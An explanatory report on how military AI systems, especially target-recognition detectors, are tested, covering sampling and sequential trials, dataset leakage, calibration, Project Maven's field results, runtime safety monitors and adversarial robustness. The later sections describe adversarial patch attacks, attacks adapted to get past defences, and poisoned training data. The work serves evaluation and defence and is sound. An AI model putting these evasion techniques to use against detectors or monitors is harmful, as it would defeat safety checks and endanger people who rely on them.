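Pairwise coverage was developed for conventional software, where a faulty combination usually fails every time. JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays*, a help page from a statistics software company, describes a failing interaction as one that fails in all the tests containing it. A detector may fail on a combination only some of the time. If it misses 30 percent of half-hidden vehicles at dusk, it has a 70 percent chance of passing a single test of that pair. Fifteen passes without a miss are also weak evidence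 of the overall success rate. Even if the tests were a random sample of real operations, they would support a claim of only about 82 percent.

Pairwise coverage can also miss failures that need three conditions at once, such as haze, dusk and a vehicle seen nose-on. The eight factors have 1,512 three-way combinations of levels, and 15 tests can contain at most 840 of them. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, by Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, describes failures that occur only when several components interact, and argues that newer algorithms make it practical to cover larger combinations. But no covering set includes factors that nobody listed or values between the chosen levels, such as a range of 1.5 km when the levels are 1, 2 and 3 km.

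The Department of Defense's AI manual lists combinatorial testing among the methods that operational tests should draw on. It suggests a similar check for stored data, in which testers measure whether the combinations of features found in the operational environment also appear in the test dataset. For a detector, testers could count the images that show tracked vehicles in snow at dusk. This takes little work, and a count of zero would reveal a gap in the dataset before anyone books a test range.

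### Stopping early

A plan with a fixed number of trials can waste range time when the answer is clear early. Sequential tests let testers stop as soon as the results are decisive under a rule they wrote beforehand. For example, suppose a detector that finds 98 percent of targets is good enough and one that finds 90 percent is not. The score starts at zero. Each detection adds 1 point and each miss subtracts 19. The detector passes when the score reaches 35 and fails when it falls to −35 or below.

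Under this rule, a detector with no misses passes after 35 trials, and one with two misses in the first five trials fails. A 90 percent detector passes about 5 percent of the time, and a 98 percent detector fails about 3 percent of the time. The 98 percent detector needs about 55 trials on average, and the 90 percent detector needs about 40. A test with a fixed number of trials and similar risks of error needs 89 trials and allows four misses.

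Extending a test without having planned to does not give the same protection. Suppose a team plans 59 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and then runs 34 more trials because a plan that allows one failure requires 93. The system now has two chances to pass, so a system with a 95 percent success rate would pass about 7.5 percent of the time, instead of the 5 percent that the team would report.

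A sequential test can also stop before it has covered the operating envelope. Thirty-five easy passes at midday would satisfy the scoring rule without any trials at dusk, so testers have to mix the conditions from the start or set a minimum number of trials for each.

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook uses "sequential testing" more broadly, for any series of tests in which earlier results shape later ones. It recommends running large batches of simulated trials to find the conditions where the system's performance is uncertain, then a few expensive live trials in those conditions. This is a good way to learn about the system, but testers can't simply report the failure rate in the live trials as the failure rate in service, because they chose conditions where failure was more likely.

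### Using earlier data

Bayesian methods let testers use evidence from before the current trial. Testers express what they already believe about the success rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and update it with the new results. This suits American operational testers, whose rules already call for reusing contractor and developmental data.

When testers combine results, they risk letting a large amount of favourable early data outweigh a small, realistic trial. Suppose a detector must find 80 percent of vehicles, and it found 95 of 100 in the supplier's tests and then 15 of 20 in an operational test. Starting from a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, the operational results alone give an estimate of 73 percent and a 23 percent probability that the detector meets the requirement. If testers count the supplier's results at full weight, the estimate rises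 to 91 percent and the probability to more than 99.9 percent. At one-tenth weight, the estimate is 80 percent, right at the requirement. The verdict therefore depends on how much weight testers give the supplier's results, which should reflect how closely the supplier's tests resembled operations.

Freeman and Kerr describe three ways of handling this problem, using published test data on the Stryker, an American wheeled armoured vehicle. The first fits one model to all the data and can include assumptions such as lower reliability in operational tests than in developmental ones. In the second, analysts reduce the weight of the earlier data by a fixed amount they choose. The third estimates that reduction from how well the two sets of data agree, which requires fewer assumptions from the analyst but much more computing.

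The researchers also checked when in the Stryker trials there would have been enough evidence to decide whether each variant met its requirement. Freeman and Kerr report that this analysis showed how many miles of testing the Army could have saved on each variant, though their summary doesn't give the mileages. The Stryker is also an easier case than most AI systems because it has no learned model, and a truck axle usually changes less between test phases than a detector that its supplier retrains every month.

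Whichever method they use, testers should decide how much weight to give the earlier data before seeing the operational results, and publish the conclusion for several different weights. The official deciding whether to field the system should know if it passes only when the supplier's data are given full weight.

### Rare, severe failures

Some failures are so serious that even a very low rate is unacceptable. Suppose a commander wants 95 percent confidence that an armed drone will attack a friendly vehicle no more than once in 100,000 sorties. The zero-failure formula requires 299,572 sorties without such an attack. At twenty sorties a day, that would take 41 years, and a software update during that time would create a new system to test. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000 sorties.

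Even a completed run would only put an upper limit on the failure rate, not rule the failure out. The limit would apply only if the sorties resembled those the drone will fly in service. An enemy looking for the failure could make it far more common than in the test.

Testers therefore look for such failures deliberately. DoD recommends search methods in which software uses each result to choose a more difficult next case. The tools for automating this assume an accredited simulation, one that an official has approved for the purpose. A successful search finds a weakness in far fewer trials than random sampling would take, but if a search finds nothing, there may still be failures in places it didn't reach.

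Simulation can also increase the number of trials. The AI manual requires test strategies to cover infrequent and dangerous conditions through modelling and simulation, and the autonomy guidebook envisages simulating trillions of scenarios faster than real time. The guidebook acknowledges that methods able to cover so many cases rely on simplifying assumptions. For example, a simulation that leaves out glare cannot reveal friendly-fire incidents caused by glare, however many sorties are simulated. For some trained models, mathematicians can instead calculate a bound on the worst error over a defined set of inputs. This requires no sampling, but the bound does not apply to inputs outside the set.

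Another approach is failure path testing, in which testers cause a fault and check that the system recovers or shuts down safely. They can cut the data link, feed in corrupt sensor readings or overload the processor. They don't have to wait years for the radio to fail on its own, so they can run hundreds of trials in a week. These trials measure how well the system copes with the fault, but not how often the fault will occur.

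In runtime assurance, a simpler, separately verified monitor watches the AI and takes over when the AI is about to break a safety limit. Suppose the AI starts to fly a drone out of its permitted area once in 1,000 sorties, and the monitor fails to stop it once in 1,000 such cases. If the two failures are independent, the drone escapes once in a million sorties. Showing that rate directly would take about three million sorties, but testers can support each of the two smaller claims with 2,995 trials, because they can test the monitor by commanding the drone to cross the boundary. If each claim has 95 percent confidence, testers can have at least 90 percent confidence in both together.

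The calculation fails if the AI and the monitor rely on the same satellite receiver, because one jammed signal could mislead both. Testers therefore have to look for shared causes of failure as well as count trials. The Department of Defense says that evidence requirements for certification can be relaxed when a validated monitor is on board, but it also calls defining the safety boundary a significant challenge. A simple monitor can easily check a map boundary or a minimum height. A rule such as "Do not attack an ambulance" is much harder to check, because the monitor would have to recognise an ambulance, which probably requires a learned model with rare failures of its own.

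## How are target-recognition models tested on data they have not seen?

A target-recognition model takes an image from a drone, satellite or missile and marks the objects in it that belong to certain classes, such as tanks or ambulances. It learns those classes from labelled examples, so a test on the same examples would partly measure what it has memorised. Testers therefore use other images, and the score is useful only if those images resemble the ones the armed force will collect later. Several models from Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, did much worse in a new place.

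### Collecting and labelling the images

According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, the data should be sound, meaning that each item is a legitimate example of what the system could receive, and complete, meaning that the items cover the whole range of possible inputs. Completeness is much harder because conditions keep changing and there are few chances to photograph rare events.

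People then draw a box around each target and name its class. *Point, click, destroy*, a 2026 review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, says training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. At one minute per image, labelling them would take one person about four weeks of work.

Testers treat the labels as the correct answers, so labelling errors distort the score. Suppose the labellers overlook the 50 faintest of 1,000 vehicles, and the model misses the same 50 plus 50 others. Its true recall (the share of real targets it finds) is 900 out of 1,000, or 90 percent, but the testers count 900 out of 950 and report about 95 percent. If a better model finds the 50 faint vehicles, the testers will count them as false alarms.

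A common remedy for labelling errors is to have two people label each image separately and a third settle their disagreements. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides from the Pentagon's AI office, also lists a tool called RealLabel that uses a model's output to find possible errors. But if testers recheck only the images where the model disagreed with the label, each correction will raise the model's score. They also need to recheck a random sample of the images where the model and the label agreed, since both may be wrong.

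### The four datasets

The Department of Defense's AI manual divides the data into four sets. Developers fit the model to the training dataset. They use the validation dataset, which comes from the same population, to check the model's progress and tune the settings that control learning. When learning is complete, developers and testers both use the test dataset to assess what the model can and can't do. The fourth set, the independent test dataset, is the only one off limits to the developer.

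Developers need the first two sets to build the model. Under the manual, they share the third with testers so that both sides evaluate the model consistently. If the developer reports a recall of 91 percent and government testers get 84 percent on the same images, they can go through the images together to find the reason. But sharing also lets the developer tune the model to those images. There is a fourth set because a good score on the shared images is weak evidence of how the model will perform on new ones.

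Under the manual, the independent set must have no instance in common with the other three. It must represent operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those for defence planning, include both new and familiar kinds of example, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. The program manager and the testers appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. The manual's wording is slightly inconsistent, because testers are told in a later paragraph to withhold "the test datasets", without the word "independent". A contract should therefore list exactly which files the developer may not see.

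Academic competitions have long used a similar safeguard. According to the National Academies, the organisers of PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, two influential image-recognition contests, withheld the labels of the test images and scored teams' results on a server. An armed force has reason to withhold the images too. A developer who sees snow in them will collect pictures of snow to train the model, and the test will no longer measure how well the model performs in conditions it was not prepared for.

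### Leakage and synthetic images

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model or its developers. With video, this can happen by accident. Suppose a drone films one tank for a minute at 25 frames a second, and a program randomly assigns 80 percent of the 1,500 frames to training and the rest to testing. Each of the 300 test frames will probably have a near-identical neighbour among the training frames, so the model can score well by memorising that tank in that field. The ban on instances common to both sets, if read literally, would allow this because the frames are different images. Testers avoid the problem by assigning all the footage from a given flight, site or vehicle to the same set.

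Scores can leak information about the test images even if the images stay secret. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true recall of 80 percent, and testers score each on 400 target vehicles. Chance alone typically moves a score by about two percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 84 percent, and the supplier will choose that one. Versions of the same model usually share many errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Testers can limit the number of submissions or keep some images back for a single final run.

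Developers generate synthetic images of some targets because real ones are so hard to get. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that pictures of pedestrians and streetlights are easier to collect than pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Synthetic images can show a missile launcher from any angle and in any light, and their labels are correct because developers specify what each image shows.

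The Department of Defense allows synthetic data even in the independent set, if the test plan clearly identifies which data are real and which are synthetic. The main danger is using the same image generator for training and testing. If it draws every launcher with unnaturally sharp edges, a model can learn to look for those edges, score well in the test and miss real launchers. Testers should report separate scores for real and synthetic images. If a model finds 95 percent of the synthetic launchers and 60 percent of a small number of real ones, the combined score depends mostly on how many synthetic images the team made.

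### Running the model and matching its detections

Before the test, the team freezes the model, including any compression for the onboard computer. It also fixes the alarm setting, which is the confidence above which a detection counts. The team should choose this setting on the validation data, because trying several on the independent set and keeping the best would tune the model to that set.

The model then processes every image, and scoring software compares its boxes with the labelled ones. A common measure is intersection over union, which is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Ultralytics, a company that makes detection software, uses a threshold of 0.50 on this ratio for one of its standard scores.

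The same error in position matters more for small objects. Suppose a nearby truck fills a box of 40 by 20 pixels, and the model's box is the right size but three pixels too far to the left. The ratio is 740 / 860, or 0.86, which counts as a match. For a distant truck that fills a box of only 8 by 4 pixels, the same error gives 20 / 44, or 0.45. The scoring software would record a missed truck and a false alarm, although an analyst would see the truck correctly marked. Testers therefore need a matching rule that suits the mission, since cueing an analyst requires less precision than guiding a missile.

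The Ultralytics score is a form of mean average precision, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) across many alarm settings and then averages the result across classes. It is useful for comparing models during development, but a unit in the field uses one setting and needs to know the model's recall and false alarms at that setting.

### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts what the model called each kind of object. The one below comes from an invented test on 1,000 vehicles.

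| True object | Called a tank | Called a military truck | Called a civilian vehicle | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tanks | 170 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 300 military trucks | 12 | 240 | 30 | 18 |
| 500 civilian vehicles | 8 | 72 | 380 | 40 |
| Empty ground | 20 | 15 | 35 | Not countable |

The model found 170 of the 200 tanks, a recall of 85 percent. It raised 210 tank alarms, of which 170 were correct, so its precision for tanks was 81 percent. The 40 wrong alarms count equally against precision, although 12 were military trucks, 20 were empty ground and 8 were civilian vehicles. The worst result in the table is that the model classified 80 of the 500 civilian vehicles as military, 72 of them as military trucks, which the tank scores don't show. A commander choosing targets on a road full of refugees would need to know how often the model makes this error before considering its tank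 scores.

Since an average can hide poor performance in one operating condition, testers should also give a matrix for each condition, with the number of objects in it. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the success rate of Maven models fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The average would be 66 percent if nine in ten test images came from Afghanistan, and 50 percent if half did.

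### Rare targets and false alarms

Precision also depends on how common targets are. Suppose a model has a recall of 90 percent and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of non-targets. If half of 10,000 objects are targets, it finds 4,500 of the 5,000 targets and raises 50 false alarms, so its precision is 4,500 / 4,550, or 99 percent. If only 1 percent of the objects are targets, the same model finds 90 of the 100 targets and raises 99 false alarms on the other 9,900 objects, so its precision is 90 / 189, or 48 percent.

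| Targets among 10,000 objects | Targets found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% | 94.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% | 99.0% |

As targets become rarer, the model's precision falls sharply, but its accuracy rises. The Department of Defense's AI manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions. With 100 targets among 10,000 objects, software that never raised an alarm would be 99 percent accurate, slightly better than the model. Test sets often contain a far higher share of targets than a real landscape does, because images of empty fields are of little use to developers and labellers are expensive. Testers can correct for this by estimating how common targets are in the area of operations and recalculating precision for that rate. To reach 90 percent precision when one object in a hundred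 is a target, this model would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

This calculation requires a count of non-targets, which testers can't make in a wide satellite image because any patch of ground, shadow or roof could set off an alarm. They instead count false alarms per square kilometre or per flight hour. In 2021, an officer of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps spoke of analysts searching 700 square kilometres of imagery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Over that area, a detector with one false alarm for every two square kilometres would raise 350 false alarms. If the area held 20 target vehicles and the detector found 18, an analyst would have 368 alarms to check, which would take about an hour at ten seconds each. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the search would take without the detector.

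### Calibration

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each detection. A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 180 of every 200 detections at 90 percent confidence are correct. Testers check this by grouping detections by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. Like precision, good calibration on a test set full of targets won't carry over to a place where targets are rare, because false alarms will make up a larger share of the detections there.

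In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an extreme example from an Air Force experiment, Defense One reported. The model first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence was 90 percent.

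Simpson blamed the training data. His figures were approximate, and the article doesn't give the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result can't show which change hurt performance, though a designed experiment could have separated their effects.

### Simulated blur, weather and altitude

Testers can simulate some new conditions by degrading images they already have. For example, they can add blur to 500 labelled images in several steps and run the frozen model at each step. Suppose recall is 92 percent on the original images, 90 with slight blur, 85 with moderate blur and 55 with heavy blur. The model can still be used with a slightly dirty lens, but the operating envelope should stop somewhere around moderate blur. Every step uses the same vehicles and backgrounds, so only blur can have caused the drop. Testers can do the same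 with haze, rain and sensor noise, alone and in combination.

Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* describes the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which the company develops for this purpose. NRTK is meant for conditions that arise without enemy action, so patterns designed to fool a model need separate tests.

Altitude is harder to imitate. A seven-metre tank that spans 70 pixels when photographed from 1,000 metres overhead spans only 35 when the same camera is at 2,000 metres. Shrinking the stored image to half its width and height reproduces that loss of detail, but not the haze from the extra kilometre of air. It also doesn't change the viewing angle, so shrinking oblique images would not have exposed the weakness that Simpson described. Similarly, software that simulates snow can whiten the ground but may leave out the tracks behind a vehicle or the snow on its roof.

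Testers can check a simulated condition by comparing it with the real one. They photograph the same vehicles on a clear day and a hazy day, add simulated haze to the clear images, and compare how much the model's recall drops under each kind of haze. If recall drops 5 percentage points under simulated haze and 20 under real haze, the simulation leaves out something important. A large drop under simulated haze is still a useful warning, and the simulation costs much less than a flight.

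### Shared tools and model accreditation

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is the Pentagon's shared test-software program. It grew out of what Kitware, one of its contractors, describes in *CDAO JATIC* as fragmented defence testing, with programs writing their own tools that may not work together. In November 2022, CDAO invited vendors to develop prototypes for testing object detection and image classification (Bennet, 2022, *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*).

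The resulting tools cover much of the process described above. By early 2024, the CDAO slides listed Terminus, for splitting data without bias across subgroups, and Gradient, for producing standard reports. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists NRTK and a set of tools called DataEval. One DataEval tool finds duplicates and outliers. Another looks for correlations that could teach a model a shortcut, such as every tank in the training images standing on sand. A third measures irreducible error, the error that no model could avoid with those data, for example because tanks and trucks look identical at ten pixels across. The last detects statistical differences between training data and operational data.

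CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* still lists JATIC among its testing resources. Some of JATIC's software is also being developed outside the original program. OpenTeams' *Checkmaite* describes an application that began as a way to use all the JATIC tools together and has since broadened its focus. The tools' availability doesn't mean that a given weapon program has used them, and they don't supply test images. A program that has images from Afghanistan but none from the Philippines can use the tools to test its model only on the images from Afghanistan.

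The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, runs a separate scheme for approving models. It calls this accreditation, a word defence testers more often use for approving a simulation. The scheme started in August 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that in 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them within Maven, and had formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", a short document on a model's performance and limits.

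The agency has since invited companies to put their models through a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Buyers could treat accredited models as vetted for operational use, which might help the companies win contracts. Buyers would still need to check that the agency tested the model on the sensor, targets and terrain of the intended mission.

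### Maven's results in the field

Public accounts of Maven's first months seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats press reports that the team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017 and that, after a week of combat trials, it could identify people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes an early deployment in Somalia where special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

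The two accounts describe different deployments and may also use different measures. A detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and raises 100 false alarms has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 44 percent. One official could truthfully call it 80 percent accurate while another said most of its detections were wrong.

Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early algorithms processed each video frame separately. The boxes they drew around objects flickered on and off, which distracted the analysts, and the analysts soon stopped using the software. At 25 frames a second, a detector with 80 percent recall per frame loses its box in five frames every second on average. A test on still images would measure that recall but would not reveal the flicker. The same software later had an early success when it detected a person hiding in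 bushes whom no human screener had seen.

The best-known comparisons with human analysts are now old. At the 2021 event, the Army officer said that AI alone had 44 percent precision in a recent test, against about 85 percent for people alone. When AI showed people where to look, their precision exceeded 95 percent and the work took about one hour instead of more than five, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Press reports in 2024 said that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. The 44 and 60 percent figures come from different tests and may not measure the same thing, so the higher figure may not show progress.

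The war in Ukraine was an unplanned test of target-recognition models in new conditions. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that in early 2022 the algorithms weren't adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. *Point, click, destroy* reports that tanks with their turrets blown off also caused trouble. Overnight retraining was probably the right choice in a war, but each retrained model needed its own testing, and images of the column could no longer serve as independent test data because the models had learned from them.

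Bateman and Manson discuss a more recent effort to adapt Maven algorithms to run on drones and recognise Chinese warships, using a large amount of data from the Indo-Pacific. In a demonstration in the summer of 2025, the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson concluded that automatic target recognition "has not been successful on these drones". She attributed this partly to late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, none of which a good score on stored images would have revealed.

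Public accounts of the models in use in 2026 mostly report speed and volume. According to The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, the director of NGA said that the models' delay in processing images had improved by 80 percent in a year. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Maven Smart System is the platform on which users view detections and plan strikes, so its speed is little evidence of how often the underlying recognition models are wrong. The Pentagon may have current error rates in classified reports. Manson argues that the public needs concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't.

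The platform already collects some of the data needed to calculate such rates, because users review the labels that the models produce. If users check carefully, the share of labels they accept estimates the models' precision. But Kraus quotes an officer who described accepting labels in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Approvals made that quickly are poor evidence that the labels are correct, so someone else would have to recheck a sample.

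Analysts also can't estimate how many targets the model missed from the detections they accepted and rejected. They have to search images in which the model found nothing. Suppose the model correctly finds 900 vehicles and leaves 100,000 image tiles unmarked. Analysts search 1,000 of those tiles at random and find three missed vehicles, which suggests about 300 missed vehicles in total and a recall of 900 / 1,200, or 75 percent. With only three misses in the sample, the true recall could be from about 50 to 94 percent. Searching 10,000 tiles would narrow the range considerably, but it would take up analysts' time, which Maven was supposed to free for other work.

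## How is resistance to deliberate deception tested?

An average score measures how often a system fails in conditions that arise by chance, but an enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of the trucks in an independent test dataset, but only 20 percent of trucks with a certain pattern on their roofs. The score doesn't reflect this weakness because no truck in the dataset has the pattern. An enemy who discovers the weakness can paint the pattern on every truck, and the detector will then miss most of them.

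A test that includes attacks can still hide a defence's weakness to some of them if testers report only the average score. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to make a detector miss an object or report one that isn't there. Detection of people was scored out of 100 using average precision, which combines precision and recall across alarm settings. A defence called Zmask averaged 57 across the attacks and detectors but scored 6 in its worst case. An attacker who can try several patches and keep the best one will get a result close to 6.

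### Describing the attacker

An adversarial test needs a description of the attacker in addition to what an ordinary test needs. This description, called an attacker model or threat model, states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget of time, money and attempts. Without it, two teams could report conflicting results for the robustness of the same detector because one broke it using its stolen parameters and the other failed using only public photographs.

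Testers often classify attackers by their knowledge of the model and their access to it. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters, a black-box attacker can see only its outputs, and a grey-box attacker has something in between. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds a "hidden-box" level, at which the attacker apparently can't query the model at all.

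*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of car detection from above, describes its attacker model in unusual detail. The attacker wants to hide his own car and may put one printed patch on its roof. He can't change anything else in the scene or use the test images to design the patch. To test whether a realistic attack works, the study gives him a public detector and training images like the defender's, but no knowledge of the defence. To look for the defence's breaking point, it gives him the defended model itself.

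Testers also have to define a successful attack, and their choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. One detector in the study, retrained on local images, had an average confidence of 0.96 in the cars present. A patch designed against it cut this to 0.14. At the usual alarm threshold of 0.50, the detector would have missed most of the cars. But its average precision was still 0.95 out of 1, because the cars still scored higher than the background. A report that gave only average precision would have shown almost no effect from the patch.

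Finally, the test needs a comparison without the attack. Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *REDPHYS*, tried 12 attack methods on 13 models that answer questions about images. They counted an attack as successful when the model gave a wrong answer. One method, which confined its changes to physically plausible parts of the image, succeeded 33 percent of the time on average. The models also got about 33 percent of the questions wrong with no attack, so this method seems to have had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues included a second control, a patch with a random pattern. It lowered confidence to between 0.78 and 0.90 in most of the defended models, which shows how much of the attack's effect came from covering part of the roof with any pattern.

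### From the screen to a printed patch

In a digital test, software inserts the patch into stored images. Testers can run thousands of trials this way and control the patch exactly. In a physical test, they print the patch, put it on a person or vehicle and photograph it. The printer changes the colours, the surface reflects light, and the camera may blur the pattern.

Zheng and colleagues tested patch attacks and defences both digitally and physically. The digital comparison was based on 94,000 images. For the physical test, they printed 30 types of patch and took 540 frames with a phone at distances of up to nine metres, under five light levels and from angles spanning 180 degrees. The attacks weakened with distance, and average precision rose from about 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved back to nine metres. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing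 the camera, with scores 30 to 50 percent lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences.

The ranking of the defences also changed. On screen, the top three were NutNet (76.5), PAD (76.1) and NAPGuard (75.9), while detectors without a defence scored 30.7. In the photographs, many of the other defences outperformed PAD, which still found and removed the patches but often misidentified people as patches and removed them too. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, too slow for live video. NAPGuard and a simpler defence called LGS, which had scored 71.6 on screen, still worked against printed patches.

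These results are more useful as a warning about screen tests than as a guide to military performance. Thirty patches, five light levels and three distances make 450 combinations at a single angle, so 540 frames can't cover them all at more than one angle. The targets were also pedestrians a few metres away.

Wang and colleagues used a more military viewpoint, that of a fixed camera looking down on a side street. They kept 63 of their 843 images for testing. Their defence, ARMOR, retrains a detector on images with the background blacked out and random patches placed on the cars. The table gives each model's average confidence in detecting the cars when the patches were designed without knowledge of the defence.

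| Model | No patch | Patch on screen | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Retrained on local images | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

These three models ranked in the same order on screen and in print, but they were the only ones tested against the printed patch. Rival defences such as PAD were tested only on screen, so the results can't show whether their ranking would change in print, as the ranking did in the pedestrian study.

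A second physical test used palm-sized toy cars to imitate motion blur. With a patch on the roof, ARMOR's confidence was 0.59 and the retrained detector's was 0.23. Without a patch, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65 and the retrained detector's was 0.95. A force that expects few enemy vehicles to carry patches might reasonably choose the retrained detector despite its weaker defence. Testers should therefore always report how much a defence lowers performance when there is no attack.

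### Attacks adapted to the defence

Developers usually design defences against the attacks they know. If a defence looks for a feature that known patches share, testing it on a fixed set of patches shows only that it recognises that feature. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and searches for a patch that gets past it.

In Wang and colleagues' on-screen tests, the retrained detector's average confidence was 0.36 against a fixed patch and 0.14 against an adapted one. ARMOR's fell from 0.73 to 0.62, still above the alarm threshold. They then tried five variations of the adapted attack, and the most effective lowered ARMOR's average to 0.48, just below the threshold. Testing only the first adapted attack would have missed this. They did not print any of the adapted patches, so ARMOR's physical results apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about it.

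In the pedestrian study, adapting the attacks changed the ranking again. LGS had worked well in the photographs, but adapted attacks got past it fairly easily. PAD had done worse in the photographs but resisted the adapted attacks well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the complexity of PAD's model, which makes successful attacks hard to find. Someone with a better search method may still find one, so PAD may be less secure than this result suggests. On the aerial images, PAD was among the defences whose confidence fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, even though the patch was adapted to the underlying detector and not to PAD.

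Testers can also check how a defence handles unfamiliar attacks by withholding some types of patch from its developer, just as they withhold images. Zheng and colleagues retrained several defences on a wide variety of patches, then tested them on a type they had left out. One defence's score rose from 4 to 71 and another's only from 18 to 22, a larger gap than scores on familiar patches would have predicted.

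Certified defences avoid part of this problem by mathematically guaranteeing a result against any patch within stated limits, such as a maximum size and number. The guarantee holds even if an enemy adapts the attack to the defence, but not if the enemy uses larger patches, or more of them, than the limits allow. Certified defences also tend to perform less well. In one comparison with a single patch, the better of two certified defences scored 69, and the best uncertified one scored 87.

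### Camouflage, decoys, jamming and poisoned data

Most published measurements concern patches, although armies have much more experience with camouflage and decoys. Testers can add both to an ordinary field trial. The reconnaissance drone's specification excluded them, but a brigade that expects to meet them could add 100 passes over vehicles under nets and 100 over inflatable tanks. Testers would then measure the share of hidden vehicles the drone finds and the share of decoys it reports as tanks.

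Such a trial covers only the tricks that testers think of. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre recounts a DARPA exercise in which eight US Marines tried to reach an AI-equipped sensor without being detected. Engineers had trained the system on Marines walking around. Some somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, even though they had no access to the model and spent almost nothing, which makes them very weak attackers in attacker-model terms.

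Disguising an attack can also make it less powerful. In the pedestrian study, undefended detectors scored above 70 against patches that resembled natural pictures, compared with about 34 to 44 against several more noticeable types. Most defences, however, barely helped against the natural-looking patches. Testers should report how noticeable an attack is as well as how much it reduces performance.

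Jamming interferes with the signals that a system relies on, such as its radio link or satellite navigation. Britain, the United States and Australia tested resistance to it in a trial called TORVICE in South Australia in late 2023. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes how Australian scientists simulated electronic, electro-optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic vehicles. It gives no figures for how often the vehicles completed their missions, so it does not show how well they resisted the attacks.

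Poisoned training data is harder to test for because the attack happens before the test begins. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, gives the example of an intruder who alters stored training data so that a model performs well on test ranges but badly in one environment. Testers can instead plant altered items in a copy of the training data, count how many the program's checks catch, and retrain the model to measure the effect of the ones they miss. This measures how well the checks work on the kinds of poison planted, but doesn't show that a delivered model is clean.

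### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run the best-known public programs in this field. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which ran in the early 2020s, developed defences and ways to evaluate them. Its researchers released much of their work openly, including Armory, a testing platform, and APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs showing 60 types of printed patch. These let different laboratories repeat the same attacks, but mostly on recorded data.

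According to DARPA's web page for *SABER*, the program that followed, researchers had usually tested attacks under far more controlled conditions than a battlefield offers, and nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings. The agency therefore considered the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems largely unknown.

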